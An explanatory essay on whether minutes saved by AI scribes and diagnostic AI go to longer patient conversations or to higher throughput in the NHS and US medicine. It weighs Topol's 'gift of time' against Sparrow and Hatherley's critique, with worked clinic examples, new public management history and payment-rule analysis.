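# Whether time saved by medical AI goes to patient care or to higher throughput under new public management

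## The promise of more time for patients, and how it can be tested

An AI scribe is software that listens to a medical consultation and drafts the clinical note. The National Health Service (NHS), Britain's publicly funded health system, calls it ambient voice technology. If a scribe saves a doctor two minutes per consultation, it saves half an hour over a session of fifteen patients, and someone has to decide how to use that time. The doctor could talk to each patient for longer, or the clinic could book more patients. The doctor could also go home on time, catch up on test results and letters, train a junior colleague, or write up each visit in enough detail to support a higher bill. Alternatively, an employer could employ fewer doctors to see the same number of patients.

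Promoters of medical AI mostly talk about better conversations with patients. The American cardiologist Eric Topol, for example, promised "the gift of time" in a 2019 review for the NHS. Critics reply that a health service run on productivity targets will fill the saved time with more patients. Some official announcements promise both, although the same minute cannot be used for both. NHS England's *NHS backs AI notetaking to free up more face-to-face care* (2026) promises time face to face with the patient in its title, but its text puts the saving at "up to 2 or 3 minutes" per consultation and offers clinicians "more time for them to see other patients".

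### How the tools save time

Cresswell, Rose and colleagues (2026), in *The Regional Implementation of an Electronic Health Record–Integrated Ambient Scribe*, observed ambient scribes in use in general practices and hospital clinics in the English Midlands. The clinician greets the patient, asks for consent and starts the recording, then mostly does not type. The software separates the voices and turns the speech into text. A large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, then converts the transcript into a structured note, and sometimes a referral or discharge letter as well. The clinician checks and corrects the draft. If the scribe is not connected to the patient record, the clinician also has to copy and paste the text into it.

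Checking an AI scribe's notes takes up some of the time it saves. Scribes sometimes invent or omit details, and Cresswell and colleagues cite earlier work in which some clinicians still spent considerable time editing. A scribe can reduce documentation time, the minutes a clinician spends writing notes in the patient record. This is only part of total time in the record, which also includes reading results, ordering tests and answering messages. Researchers separately count time spent in the electronic record outside scheduled clinic hours, such as in the evening, as after-hours record work.

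Two minutes is a generous saving to plan a clinic around, because two studies that used observers to time the work found less than half of that. *Ambient scribe in general practice*, in which observers timed the doctors continuously, found a saving of 42.7 seconds per consultation. Tan and Heng (2026), in *Impact of an Ambient AI Scribe Among Clinicians and Patients*, also used observers, at a hospital in Singapore, and found a saving of 0.8 minutes. *Beyond human ears* cites a higher figure, a median saving of 2.6 minutes per appointment in a study of 45 clinicians in 17 specialties.

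AI that reads scans examines an X-ray or CT image, marks what looks abnormal and may move urgent cases up the queue. Reordering the queue gets sick patients seen sooner but doesn't save radiologists time. The software saves them time only if it helps them read each image faster or replaces one of two human readers. NHS England paid for chest-scan tools in roughly half of English hospital trusts, according to Nuffield Trust's *Evaluation of AI in chest diagnostics*. The same research institute's *Mixed-method evaluation of implementing artificial intelligence in chest diagnostics for lung disease* (2024) noted that there was little real-world evidence on what such tools do.

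Radiologists spend much of their day away from patients, so time saved in that work does not lengthen a conversation with a patient. *How would clinicians use time freed up by technology?* (2024), a briefing from the British charity the Health Foundation, quotes Stephen Harden, a vice-president of the Royal College of Radiologists. He expected technology to let radiologists interpret more scans in a set period, "to have greater patient throughput". That is a good use of the time for someone waiting on a cancer scan.

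### New public management, in the NHS and beyond

The critics' case depends on how managers run health services. New public management means running public services with methods taken from business: explicit targets, measured outputs, competition or contracts, and managers answerable for results. The political scientist Christopher Hood gave it the name, according to Page and McLean, in *Christopher Cropper Hood*, a British Academy memoir. Hood (1991), in *A Public Management for All Seasons?*, called it "a loose term" for a set of doctrines that had dominated administrative reform in many rich countries since the late 1970s. There were seven:

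- Named managers at the top should be visible and free to manage, because accountability needs a person to hold responsible.
- Organisations should define their goals and their indicators of success, preferably as numbers, and especially for professional services.
- Money and rewards should follow measured results rather than correct procedure.
- Large public bodies should break up into smaller units with their own budgets.
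- Providers should compete for fixed-term contracts, on the theory that rivalry lowers costs and raises standards.
- Public bodies should adopt private-sector styles of hiring, reward and public relations.
- Everyone should be sparing with resources and "do more with less".

Hood did not think the seven doctrines were fully consistent, and traced them to two bodies of thought that fit together awkwardly. The new institutional economics contributed user choice, transparency and close attention to incentives. Business managerialism, which grew out of the scientific management movement, contributed the belief that professional managers with wide discretion could improve any organisation by measuring and adjusting its output. Managerialism dominated in Britain.

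Hood also listed objections to new public management. Some critics thought it was hype. Others said it had produced a boom in performance indicators without making services cheaper, or that it served the careers of managers and consultants. Hood himself was interested in a further objection, that no single style of management can serve every administrative value equally well. Nobody had definitively tested any of these claims when Hood wrote.

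The doctrines about numerical indicators and paying for measured output matter most for how saved minutes are used. It is easier to count appointments than to measure whether a patient felt listened to, so managers and researchers use a proxy metric, something easy to count that stands in for something hard to measure. Consultation length is a common proxy for quality of care.

New public management reached the NHS in stages. The Griffiths report of 1983 led the NHS to introduce general managers in 1984. The 1989 white paper *Working for Patients* proposed an internal market, and the National Health Service and Community Care Act 1990 created one by separating the bodies that buy care from the hospitals that provide it. *I am there just to get on with it*, a study of patient and public involvement staff in health research, dates the formal arrival of new public management in the NHS to that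 Act. *‘All the stars were aligned’?*, a history of England's health research institute, recounts that the Labour governments after 1997 kept much of the approach. By January 2006 they had also introduced Payment by Results, which the King's Fund (2011) describes as output-based reimbursement of hospitals. It is a form of activity-based payment, in which hospitals or clinicians earn according to the number and type of treatments or visits they deliver.

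*Understanding staff perspectives of quality in practice in healthcare* (Farr and Cressey, 2015) describes how English health professionals once had the autonomy to manage their own performance, but by 2015 national policy defined good performance and separate bodies audited it against external standards. The internal market has since largely gone, but the targets, output measures and interest in productivity remain. In health statistics, productivity means the amount of care delivered divided by the staff, money and other inputs used. Seeing an extra patient with the same staff therefore raises a clinic's measured productivity, while giving every patient two more minutes raises it only if the statistics also count the improvement in care.

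Hood's doctrines do not strictly describe most American hospitals and medical practices, which are not public bodies, but activity-based payment puts similar pressure on their doctors. Each medical service has a score in relative value units (RVUs) that is used for payment, and many employers measure a doctor's output by total RVUs. A doctor with spare minutes can raise the total by seeing more patients, or by documenting a visit so that it qualifies for a higher score.

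The chief of primary care at a Florida health system reports that about a year after AI scribes were introduced, appointments per day were up 6% and documentation time per encounter was down 17.5% (*AI scribes boost RVUs, but may increase costs*, Becker's Physician Leadership). These are before-and-after figures from one organisation, so they also reflect any other changes that year. Even the best American data could not directly test the claim about the NHS, because it would show where saved time goes when payment follows activity, not what English managers do with it under national targets.

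### Time saved, direct patient time and throughput

Arguments about "more time for patients" often conflate three quantities that can change independently. Time saved is the reduction in minutes needed for a task, regardless of how the freed minutes are used. Direct patient time is the minutes the clinician spends talking to, examining or treating the patient. Throughput is the number of patients seen, or scans read, in a given period.

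A hypothetical clinic runs three-hour sessions of fifteen twelve-minute appointments. In each appointment, the doctor spends eight minutes with the patient and four writing the note. An AI scribe then cuts the time for the note to two minutes.

| Use of the saved time | Patients seen | Minutes with each patient | Minutes with patients in total | Share of appointment spent with patient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
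| Before the scribe | 15 | 8 | 120 | 67% |
| Longer conversations | 15 | 10 | 150 | 83% |
| More patients | 18 | 8 | 144 | 80% |
| Earlier finish | 15 | 8 | 120 | 80% |

Total minutes with patients rise whether a clinic lengthens its conversations or sees more patients. A manager could therefore truthfully report more time with patients even if each patient still got eight minutes. The share of the doctor's working day spent with patients is an even weaker guide, because it also rises when the doctor leaves half an hour early. Researchers need both the minutes per patient and the number of patients to tell how the saved time was used.

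Tan and Heng came close to collecting data on both patient care and throughput. Five trained observers timed nine clinicians across 169 consultations, some with an AI scribe and some without. With the scribe, documentation time fell from 5.3 to 4.5 minutes per consultation, and the share of time in eye contact with the patient rose from 69.6% to 77.1%. Neither consultation length nor total time per patient changed significantly. *Impact of an Ambient AI Scribe Among Clinicians and Patients* also reports 9.0 patients per session with the scribe and 9.8 without, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

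Tan and Heng conclude that scribes shift effort toward the patient rather than speeding up turnover. That seems right for the nine clinicians in the sessions studied, though they chose which sessions to use the scribe in. But clinics generally book patients before the session starts, so a doctor who finishes a note early cannot see an extra patient. The pressure that critics worry about would come later, when a manager sees the time saved and changes the booking template to fit in more patients, so a study of a few months under existing schedules would miss it.

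Changing the template is harder than the invented clinic suggests, because the time is saved a few minutes at a time. York Health Economics Consortium's *Does saving healthcare professionals’ time really save money?* argues that two isolated minutes will rarely let a clinician see another patient, but that such minutes could if they were combined into an uninterrupted hour. It gives the example of a £25,000 technology that frees 1,500 nursing hours a year. At £50 an hour, that time is worth £75,000, so the net gain is £50,000 if nurses use every hour productively. If they can redeploy only a third of the hours, the technology breaks even, and if they redeploy fewer, it costs more than it saves.

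Shand and Morris (2026), in *Ambient voice technology in health care*, think that without deliberate planning the saved time often becomes "breathing space rather than measurable throughput". They see some value in that breathing space, but it means that saving time does not automatically lead to more patients being seen or to longer conversations. The Health Innovation Network's *What is a minute saved by AVT worth to the NHS?* (2026) therefore advises NHS organisations to agree how they want to use the saved time before they introduce the technology. This advice is timely because national planning guidance already expects providers to deploy it quickly.

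### How much evidence there is

Researchers have rarely studied how health staff use the time that technology saves. The Health Foundation's 2024 briefing included a survey asking clinicians how they would spend freed-up time and a rapid evidence review commissioned from the Evidence Centre. The reviewers looked for published and unpublished work in English, from any country, dated between January 2010 and September 2023. They found about 35,500 studies that mentioned the effect of digital and telephone technology on staff time or workload. Two-thirds of these appeared to contain no empirical data. Only 28 described how staff used any of the time saved, and three of those came from the United Kingdom.

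Twenty-eight out of 35,500 is less than 0.1%. The reviewers gave a cautious estimate of under 1% because they worked mainly from abstracts and expected to have missed some studies. They would have had to miss more than 300 relevant papers for the true share to reach 1%. Their review was a quick look at the size of the literature and did not appraise the quality of the studies.

Evidence on how saved time is used can also be weak where it exists. The Health Foundation describes a German study of speech recognition in which most of 31 clinicians said they would give any saved time to patient care, but this is only a statement of intent. There is firmer evidence from an Australian rheumatology department. After it adopted an electronic drug-monitoring system, its nurse-led clinics rose from two to four a week and the number of patients seen rose from 34 to 99.

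The review's cut-off date came before most of the boom in AI scribes, but newer reviews show the same pattern. *Real-World Evidence Synthesis of Digital Scribes Using Ambient Listening* screened 1,450 studies and found six on real-world impact, mostly about documentation time. Medical Economics (2026) reports on a University of Edinburgh review that kept 27 of 1,333 articles, only 13 of them empirical. That review also describes a field concentrated on accuracy, documentation burden and time saved.

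Each kind of existing evidence has gaps. Randomised trials give the strongest evidence that a scribe caused a change. Studies of clinic records can measure visits and billing across thousands of doctors, often using difference-in-differences, which compares the change among adopters with the change among non-adopters over the same period. Neither shows whether a doctor with the record open was talking to the patient, unless an observer is in the room. Surveys and interviews can cover work done at home in the evening and doctors' reasons for their choices, but they rely on what people remember or intend. Official plans show only how the time was meant to be used.

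## The argument that saved time will go to more patients

Topol made the best-known case that AI can save doctors time in his 2019 book *Deep Medicine*, but he also warned that managers might take that time away. A year later, the philosophers Robert Sparrow and Joshua Hatherley replied that managers probably would, because of how health systems earn and spend money. The two sides differ mainly over whether doctors can do anything to prevent this.

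### Topol's case

In the book's introduction, excerpted in WBUR's *How Artificial Intelligence Advances Could Actually 'Make Health Care Human Again'* (2019), Topol describes a knee replacement that left him in severe pain from a scarring disorder. The surgeon operated well, but responded to his distress by suggesting antidepressants and never called to ask how he was. A physical therapist who texted him every other day helped him far more. Topol concluded that much of what is wrong with medicine is a lack of human attention, which AI could not supply but could free time for by taking over other tasks.

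Health Populi's *Can AI Make Healthcare Human Again?* (2019), a review of Topol's book, lists three components of deep medicine. Deep phenotyping means collecting all the relevant data about one person, and deep learning is the software that finds patterns in the data. Topol thinks the third, deep empathy, matters most. Doctors spend hours typing and searching through records, and the software is supposed to lead to empathy by doing much of that work so that doctors can give the time to patients.

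On the podcast Fixing Healthcare (2020), Topol called seven minutes for a return visit "grossly inadequate" and gave twelve minutes as the average for a new patient. In a *New Yorker* essay of August 2019, reposted as Portside's *Why Doctors Should Organize*, he cited a study in which doctors spent six hours of an eleven-hour day at the keyboard. He also cited a projection by the economists on his NHS review that each minute of keyboard work doctors avoided would free 400,000 hours for patients, equivalent to hiring 230 full-time doctors. Those hours amount to one minute saved in each of 24 million encounters. The comparison with hiring is odd for a promise of longer conversations, because a health service that hired 230 more doctors would normally give them their own patients.

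Topol acknowledged in *Deep Medicine* that health systems could use the extra efficiency "to squeeze clinicians more", and that directing it to patients would take activism, especially by clinicians. According to the *New Yorker* essay, managers have often responded to past gains in productivity by making doctors see more patients, read more scans and interpret more slides. Topol blamed this partly on who runs American medicine, noting that over four decades the number of health-care administrators had grown by 3,200% and the number of doctors by 150%. He wanted doctors to form a new organisation devoted to patients rather than to doctors' incomes.

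By 2026, AI scribes had made Topol's promise concrete. *The Future of AI-Facilitated Medicine* (Topol, 2026) describes software that writes the note, schedules tests, deals with insurers and handles billing, so that the doctor can look at the patient. Topol repeats his warning that administrators could use these tools to have clinicians "see more patients in less time", which he calls destructive. His remedy is now more specific: clinicians should use their bargaining power to get longer in-person visits and keep those visits for important matters, while chatbots, telehealth and virtual coaches handle other needs. Much of the extra time would then come from having fewer visits rather than from faster notes, and employers whose income depends on the number of visits would have to accept the reduction.

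### Sparrow and Hatherley's reply

Sparrow and Hatherley (2020), in *High hopes for Deep Medicine?*, object that Topol describes what AI might make possible but neglects what institutions are likely to do with it. Their argument assumes, though they barely say so, that doctors do not set the pace of the clinic. A doctor who writes notes faster has spare minutes only until someone, usually a manager or an owner, shortens the appointments.

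The owner of a for-profit clinic has a financial reason to shorten visits. In the invented clinic above, the scribe saved enough time in each session for three more patients. If each visit brings in $100, an owner who lets the doctor use that time for longer conversations gives up $300 a session. Sparrow and Hatherley write that the economics of for-profit care "will dictate" that the time saved goes to seeing more patients.

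Public health systems have no owners seeking profit, and Sparrow and Hatherley say only that saved time is "likely" to go to more patients there too. Rising health costs push public managers to look for savings, and treating more people per day with the same staff looks like a way to save money. Fairness is also a reason to treat more patients, because some people cannot get care at all and the saved time could be used to treat them.

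Sparrow and Hatherley add that organisations fixate on what they can measure. Time per patient is easy to record and optimise, whereas care is subtle. They think that this alone would tilt institutions toward treating more patients, but the argument is weaker than it looks, because a manager who can measure the length of an appointment can set a minimum as easily as a maximum. Measurement explains why managers pay attention to appointment length, but not why they would want shorter appointments, which requires pressure on cost or access.

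Topol's solution is for doctors to organise, which Sparrow and Hatherley call a hope rather than a prediction. They expect AI to weaken doctors just when Topol needs them to be strong. It may make hard-won skills redundant and break complex jobs into pieces that less qualified staff can do. Authority may shift to the people who design and manage the IT, and hospitals may use AI to monitor how doctors perform. American doctors also failed in the past to win universal healthcare, to stop managed care in the 1990s and to keep out badly designed electronic records in the 2000s. Topol describes much the same history in his own essay. Health-management organisations, which he says mostly shifted control from doctors to managers, grew from 3 million patients in 1970 to 80 million in 1999, and the main medical societies helped negotiate the payment rate for RVUs instead of seriously challenging it.

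### Support from Britain and from emergency medicine

Sparrow and Hatherley offer little evidence about public systems, but Kerasidou's *Artificial intelligence and the ongoing need for empathy, compassion and trust* (2020) provides some from England. One example is the Mid Staffordshire hospital trust, where failures in patient care led to a public inquiry. The inquiry's chair, Robert Francis, said in 2017 that under pressure to balance budgets and raise productivity, "It all became about figures in the books". Kerasidou also cites research from 2017 in English accident and emergency departments, where pressure to meet targets made it harder for doctors and nurses to practise empathetic care. Neither example involves time saved by AI, but both show that a public system can neglect attention to patients even without a profit motive. This makes it less likely that such a system would return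 saved time to patient care unprompted.

Kerasidou doubts the gift of time for a different reason. It assumes that people will go on valuing empathy from humans. Patients and health systems might come to care more about accuracy and efficiency, and then few people would fight to keep the saved time for patients. Topol's 2026 essay provides some support for this concern. It cites a review of fifteen studies comparing text conversations with chatbots and with clinicians, and in all but two, patients rated the chatbots as more empathetic. A manager could cite that result as a reason to leave empathy to software.

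*The productivity trap* (2026), an article in the *Emergency Care Journal*, attributes the chatbots' apparent advantage partly to the "Taylorization" of clinical work, meaning its division into standard, timed tasks that leave doctors little room to be human. The article predicts that health systems will treat time saved by AI as a "vacuum for revenue maximization" unless they redefine productive work. It proposes that they value a doctor's presence in its own right instead of measuring volume. The article extends Sparrow and Hatherley's argument to emergency care more than it adds new evidence for it.

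Some evidence from emergency care suggests that saved minutes do not automatically turn into higher throughput. Mass General Research Institute's *Ambient AI Scribes and Human Scribes Reduce Emergency Physician Documentation Burden* summarises a study, published in June 2026, of more than 198,000 encounters at four sites. AI scribes cut documentation time by 1.6 minutes per note and human scribes cut it by about 3.3 minutes, but neither raised doctors' hourly productivity. The doctors used AI scribes in only 4.3% of the encounters, roughly 8,500. An emergency department also cannot book extra patients to fill a gap, and a free doctor may still have to wait for a bed or a test result. The study is weaker evidence on whether a hospital would later roster fewer doctors.

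### All of the saved time, or only some of it

Sparrow and Hatherley write that for-profit clinics will use "any" time savings to see more patients, but their reasons don't support a claim that strong. They show that institutions are under pressure to see more patients. How much of the saved time goes to doing so depends on what limits that pressure.

A clinic can also split the savings. Suppose the invented clinic goes from fifteen patients to sixteen instead of eighteen. Notes now take 32 minutes of the three-hour session, which leaves 148 minutes for conversation, or 9.25 minutes per patient. The clinic sees one more patient than before the scribe, and each patient gets over a minute more. Throughput and minutes per patient can therefore both rise after a clinic adopts AI, so neither figure alone is enough to tell how the clinic used the saved time.

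Even an owner who cares only about money has reasons to stop short of eighteen. An extra slot earns nothing if no patient fills it, and a couple of minutes scattered between appointments are hard to turn into another paid visit. Exhausted doctors are also expensive. Topol said on Fixing Healthcare that doctors with burnout make twice as many medical errors, and an employer has to replace a doctor who resigns. Some of the time saved may also come from after-hours record work, when the clinic can't see patients, although a manager might add patients to the day knowing that doctors have less to do in the evening.

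Saved time can go to other work without any increase in throughput. Stein's *AI Scribes, Efficiency, and Professional Meaning* recounts that doctors' patient lists grew after note templates sped up writing, and that messages multiplied after online portals improved patients' access. This is one writer's reading of recent history, not a measured trend, but the portals are a useful example. Doctors who answer more messages have no more time to talk to patients in the room, and their clinics do not necessarily see more patients. Sparrow and Hatherley could therefore be right that AI will not give doctors more time with each patient, but wrong that the saved time will go to seeing more patients.

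Sauerbrei, Kerasidou and colleagues (2023), in *The impact of artificial intelligence on the person-centred, doctor-patient relationship*, reviewed 45 papers and compared Topol's hopes with Sparrow and Hatherley's doubts. They concluded that the outcome will largely depend on how much health systems value empathy compared with efficiency, and that this is mostly an empirical question. That seems right, because the premises of the argument hold more firmly in some places than in others. One optimistic paper in the review, on breast imaging, counted the same time twice by arguing that AI would give radiologists more time with patients and then proposing that they take on treatment as well as diagnosis. Sauerbrei and colleagues found it hard to see how the extra tasks would improve the relationship with patients.

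### How much control doctors have over their hours

Sparrow and Hatherley's argument depends on doctors having little power, but it allows them some. Most doctors have some say over what happens in an appointment. They can stop typing and look up, or let a patient finish a story. They have much less say over how many appointments there are. Sauerbrei (2024) makes a similar distinction about the NHS in *The Efficient Doctor-Patient Relationship*, an Oxford doctoral thesis. A general practitioner (GP) can streamline how the practice renews prescriptions, but ministers and the health department decide what mix of services the NHS should provide.

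Control also varies with who owns the practice. Messac (2023), in *Doctors Are Employees Now. It's Time for Us to Unionize*, argues that American doctors should bargain collectively because they now work for somebody else. Sparrow and Hatherley's argument fits those doctors well, but it fits less well where doctors own the practice, as many English GPs do, because they can change the appointment schedule themselves. Owners still have bills to pay and patients waiting, though, so they too may use the saved time to see more patients.

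The history of defeats is less conclusive than Sparrow and Hatherley suggest. Universal healthcare is a national political cause, and the failure to win it is weak evidence about whether the doctors in one hospital can negotiate twenty-minute appointments. Managed care and electronic records are closer comparisons, because both changed doctors' daily work against their wishes. But Topol recalls that in October 1980, during his own training, junior doctors in San Francisco went on strike over a shortage of nurses and returned only when the hospital agreed to ease it. He admits that such episodes have been rare in his career. Sparrow and Hatherley's best reply may be that most doctors who want more time for patients have not campaigned for it, although they could do so without waiting for AI.

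### When seeing more patients is the better use

Topol calls it destructive to use AI to see more patients in less time, but for someone who has waited months for an appointment, that may be the only way AI helps. In the invented clinic, the saved half hour can give fifteen people two more minutes each, or it can give a full appointment to each of three people who would otherwise have had none. If those three are ill and undiagnosed, an eight-minute appointment would probably help them more than two extra minutes would help anyone else. Sparrow and Hatherley partly concede this when they list fairness in access among the pressures on public systems. Their prediction for those systems could come true without anyone behaving badly.

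Some writers go further and question whether the doctor's appointment should be the unit of care. An article from the American Association for Physician Leadership calls the doctor-patient relationship health care's "choke point" and argues that software could manage common conditions such as high blood pressure and diabetes, with a nurse overseeing the work and a doctor stepping in only if needed. Doctors could then spend more time where patients need them. Topol similarly proposed in 2026 to keep in-person visits for important matters, though his goal was longer conversations rather than wider access.

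Sauerbrei's thesis redefines efficiency to try to settle the dispute. Engineers usually measure technical efficiency, the output from a given input, and the NHS often does too, with narrow targets such as the number of beds for a given amount of money. A hospital can do well on such a target while its patients do no better. Allocative efficiency means choosing the mix of services that produces the most health from the available resources. Sauerbrei combines this with value-based healthcare, the economist Michael Porter's approach, in which value means the health outcomes that matter to patients divided by the cost of achieving them.

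The doctor-patient relationship then counts as one of the means of producing health, which justifies spending resources on it as on any other. Sauerbrei collects evidence that it helps in four ways. Patients who understand their treatment and feel understood are more likely to follow it. Doctors who know what a patient values can suggest treatments that fit. Good conversation helps doctors work out what the symptoms mean. Some illnesses also resolve faster when the clinician is warm and empathetic.

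These benefits are much larger for some patients than for others, so Sauerbrei would allocate time by groups of patients with similar needs, giving more to people who are receiving palliative care, who must stay on a treatment for years or whose symptoms are hard to describe. Someone with a simple fracture may just want to be treated quickly and go home. Using all the saved time for longer visits would therefore waste some of it, as would using it all for throughput. Sauerbrei, who also interviewed clinicians and AI developers, thinks the NHS is drifting toward using it all for throughput.

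A longer appointment can even shorten the queue. Sauerbrei mentions patients who come back more often because the doctor had no time to explain a procedure. If four extra minutes of explanation prevent a twelve-minute return visit in more than a third of cases, the clinic saves time overall and can see more patients.

Sauerbrei's framework is a better guide to how managers should use saved time than either blanket rule, but it does not rebut Sparrow and Hatherley's prediction about how managers will use it. Sauerbrei accepts that current incentives favour speed. The framework would also be hard to put into practice, because a receptionist would have to know when booking which patients need a longer talk, and the clinic would have to measure outcomes that take years to appear. And because the relationship between doctor and patient matters in this framework for its results, replacing a doctor's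 time with software that produced the same results more cheaply would be justified. Kerasidou worries that something intangible but morally important might be lost in that replacement.

### The paradox of timesaving

Sauerbrei also sees a problem in the promise itself, which she calls the "paradox of timesaving". Policy documents suggest that AI can save doctors time on diagnosis, which they can then spend on their relationships with patients, but doctors build those relationships partly by diagnosing. A patient who comes in with tiredness may spend eight minutes describing sleep, work and a recent bereavement while the doctor tries to find the cause. If software finds the cause from a questionnaire and a blood test, the doctor has eight free minutes but no particular reason to ask about the bereavement. Sparrow and Hatherley had already noticed in 2020 that conversation can wander while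 a doctor examines and questions a patient, and that automatic data collection removes this opportunity.

To find out where the paradox applies, Sauerbrei breaks the clinical encounter into five parts and asks what the patient gains from a human in each, and whether AI could provide it.

| Part of the encounter | What the patient gains from a human | What AI would have to do |
|---|---|---|
| Administrative work | Nothing directly | Complete the paperwork |
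| Diagnosis | Someone who learns the history and context behind the symptoms | Gather and interpret the same details, including subtle ones |
| Choice of treatment | A decision that fits the patient's own goals | Take the patient's values into account |
| Keeping to treatment | An explanation of why the treatment matters | Explain the plan and follow it up |
| Caring | Warmth and empathy | Be warm and empathetic |

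Patients rarely see paperwork being done, so they lose little when a machine does it, and Sauerbrei thinks it is relatively straightforward to spend the saved time on the doctor-patient relationship instead. AI scribes largely avoid the paradox because the doctor still asks the questions and hears the answers, but the paradox applies fully to tools that take the history or make the diagnosis.

It may also apply to Topol's plan for reserving in-person visits for important matters. At a routine blood-pressure check, a patient may mention chest pain, or a doctor may get to know someone who will be seriously ill in five years. If a chatbot takes over the routine visits, the doctor may have longer appointments with people who are nearly strangers. Sauerbrei would accept that loss of familiarity where patients' outcomes did not suffer, and in some cases they already need not suffer. For example,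 patients with an uncomplicated urinary tract infection no longer need a human clinician to diagnose it.

### Whether accurate AI saves work at all

The writers discussed so far disagree about how to divide the saved time. In *Why we should not mistake accuracy of medical AI for efficiency*, Jongsma, Sand and Milota (2024) question whether there will be any. Researchers often show that an AI system is accurate at a task and then conclude that it will reduce workload or relieve staff shortages. Jongsma and colleagues say this conclusion does not follow, and they list *Deep Medicine* among the works that contain this mistake.

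Part of the objection is that medical AI creates work that nobody counted. Radiology and pathology systems need a steady supply of expert-labelled images, and if clinicians have to label them in a separate system, it adds to their day. Doctors also have to keep up their ability to read images unaided, in case the software fails. IT staff and data scientists must update the system and watch for declining accuracy.

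Sauerbrei and colleagues cite a comparison in which Watson for Oncology, an IBM system that recommended cancer treatments, took 40 seconds to process the data and produce recommendations. Doing the job by hand took 20 minutes, or 12 once oncologists knew the type of case. The comparison leaves out the time needed to check the recommendations. The software would save 11 to 19 minutes only if oncologists accepted its recommendations without going back to the data, and Sparrow and Hatherley argue that doctors who want to keep their patients' trust will have to check.

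How much doctors check the system depends on how far they trust it. Jongsma and colleagues warn that doctors who trust it too little may order unnecessary tests to follow up its findings, while those who trust it too much save time at first but may miss errors that harm patients and create more work later.

More efficient tools can also create work. Email was faster than post, so people sent far more of it, and Jongsma and colleagues point out that people now spend more time on email than they ever spent on letters. An accurate AI test could likewise lead hospitals to use it more often and for more conditions. Sauerbrei's thesis calls this the Jevons paradox. When a resource becomes more efficient to use, people may use so much more of it that total consumption rises. Faster and cheaper MRI scans, for example, can lead a health system to do so many more scans that its total spending on them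 rises. Sparrow and Hatherley say the same happened with electronic records, as institutions demanded more data once it became easier to record.

These objections apply more strongly to diagnostic AI than to scribes. In 2020 Sparrow and Hatherley thought that software would struggle to extract the meaning of a real consultation, with its accents, colloquialisms and body language. Ambient scribes now draft usable notes from such consultations. They saved less than a minute per consultation in the two studies that used observers, and 1.6 minutes per note in the emergency departments. Some of the hidden work also falls on people other than the clinician. If an IT department spends an extra day a week looking after a scribe, the doctor still saves time, but the health service as a whole saves less.

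## How targets and payment rules can absorb saved minutes

Suppose a clinic books fifteen patients at fifteen minutes each, so the session lasts three and three-quarter hours. The doctor spends ten minutes of each slot with the patient and five writing the note, then works another half hour unpaid on test results and letters after the last patient has left. An AI scribe then cuts the note to three minutes, including the time the doctor takes to check and correct it. This saves two minutes per patient, or thirty minutes over the session.

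The clinic could use the thirty minutes for two extra slots or for two more minutes with each patient, or the doctor could use them to deal with the results and letters and leave when the session ends. The table excludes any letters the two extra patients might generate.

| Use of the thirty minutes | Patients seen | Minutes with each patient | Hours worked | Visits per paid hour | Visits per hour worked |
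|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the scribe | 15 | 10 | 4.25 | 4.0 | 3.5 |
| Two extra slots | 17 | 10 | 4.25 | 4.5 | 4.0 |
| Two more minutes each | 15 | 12 | 4.25 | 4.0 | 3.5 |
| Leaving on time | 15 | 10 | 3.75 | 4.0 | 4.0 |

If a manager measures productivity as visits per paid hour, the two extra slots raise it by 13%, while longer conversations and leaving on time don't change it. Leaving on time would also raise productivity by 13% if the manager counted the hours the doctor actually worked, but payroll records leave out the unpaid half hour. If the manager counts the cost of the software as an input alongside paid hours, longer conversations and leaving on time make the clinic look slightly less productive than before.

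Five mechanisms push the clinic toward the extra slots, or take the time away before anyone can choose.

| Mechanism | Who decides | What they measure | What goes unmeasured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targets that rise with performance | Ministers and national bodies, then hospital boards | Activity or waits, compared with last year | What staff gave up to hit the target |
| Payment per visit or per RVU | Insurers and the NHS set prices, employers set salaries | Visits and procedures | Attention within a visit |
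| Shorter appointment slots | Clinic managers, or doctors who own the practice | Slots offered and filled | Whether patients had time to finish |
| Budgets cut in advance | National payers | Average productivity in past years | Whether a particular clinic saved any time |
| Demand that grows as waits fall | Patients and the doctors who refer them | Length of the queue | People who need care but never joined the queue |

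### Targets that rise with performance

Economists who studied Soviet factories described a ratchet effect. Planners based each year's target on the previous year's output, so a director who far exceeded one target could expect a harder one the next year. Bevan and Hood (2006), in *What's Measured Is What Matters*, quote the advice that a wise director fulfils the plan "105 per cent, but never 125 per cent". They also cite research that found clear ratchet effects in NHS cost targets in the 1990s.

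If the clinic reports seventeen patients per session this year, next year's target will probably start from seventeen. The doctor cannot then take back the saved half hour for longer conversations without appearing to perform worse. Doctors who expect this have a reason to understate the time saved or quietly use it up. A clinic's own estimate of the saving may therefore depend on what staff think managers will do with the number, which is a problem for researchers too.

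### Payment per visit

Under NHS England's *2026/27 NHS Payment Scheme* (2026), hospitals earn a published price for each unit of planned care, including operations, first outpatient appointments and scans. A fixed annual sum covers most other hospital care, with separate rules for emergency care and a few other services. A hospital therefore earns more if it fills its two extra slots with new patients, but not if it fills them with ordinary follow-up appointments or gives every patient two more minutes. General practice is outside the scheme, so GPs do not face this incentive.

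NHS England also pays hospitals for some work done without an appointment. Its *2026/27 NHS Payment Scheme Annex D* (2026) describes a price for clinical and administrative tasks that end a patient's officially recorded wait without the patient present. NHS England set this price below that of an outpatient appointment but high enough to act as an incentive. The doctor's spare half hour could go into this work, and the hospital would earn income without any patient getting a longer conversation or an extra visit.

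The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) runs Medicare, the US federal insurance programme mainly for people over 65. CMS's *Calendar Year (CY) 2026 Medicare Physician Fee Schedule (PFS) Proposed Rule* (2025) explains how it converts relative value units (RVUs) into payments. Each service has RVUs for the doctor's work, the cost of running the practice and malpractice insurance. CMS adjusts these for local costs, adds them up and multiplies the total by a dollar amount. For 2026, it proposed $33.42 for most doctors. A service worth 3 RVUs would pay about $100 before the local adjustment.

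Many employers then pay doctors by the work component alone, according to VMG Health's *How the 2026 Medicare Physician Fee Schedule Could Affect Physician Compensation Models* (2026). This gives the doctor, as well as the clinic, a financial reason to fill the half hour with patients. But a longer visit can sometimes earn a higher score, because CMS classes ordinary office visits as time-based services.

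In Healthcare Dive's *Could artificial intelligence increase clinician burden?*, Graham Walker, a doctor who helps lead technology development at Kaiser Permanente's medical group, said the easiest way to raise revenue is to tell clinicians to go faster and "see maybe just one more patient". He called the temptation to do this "absolutely a worry".

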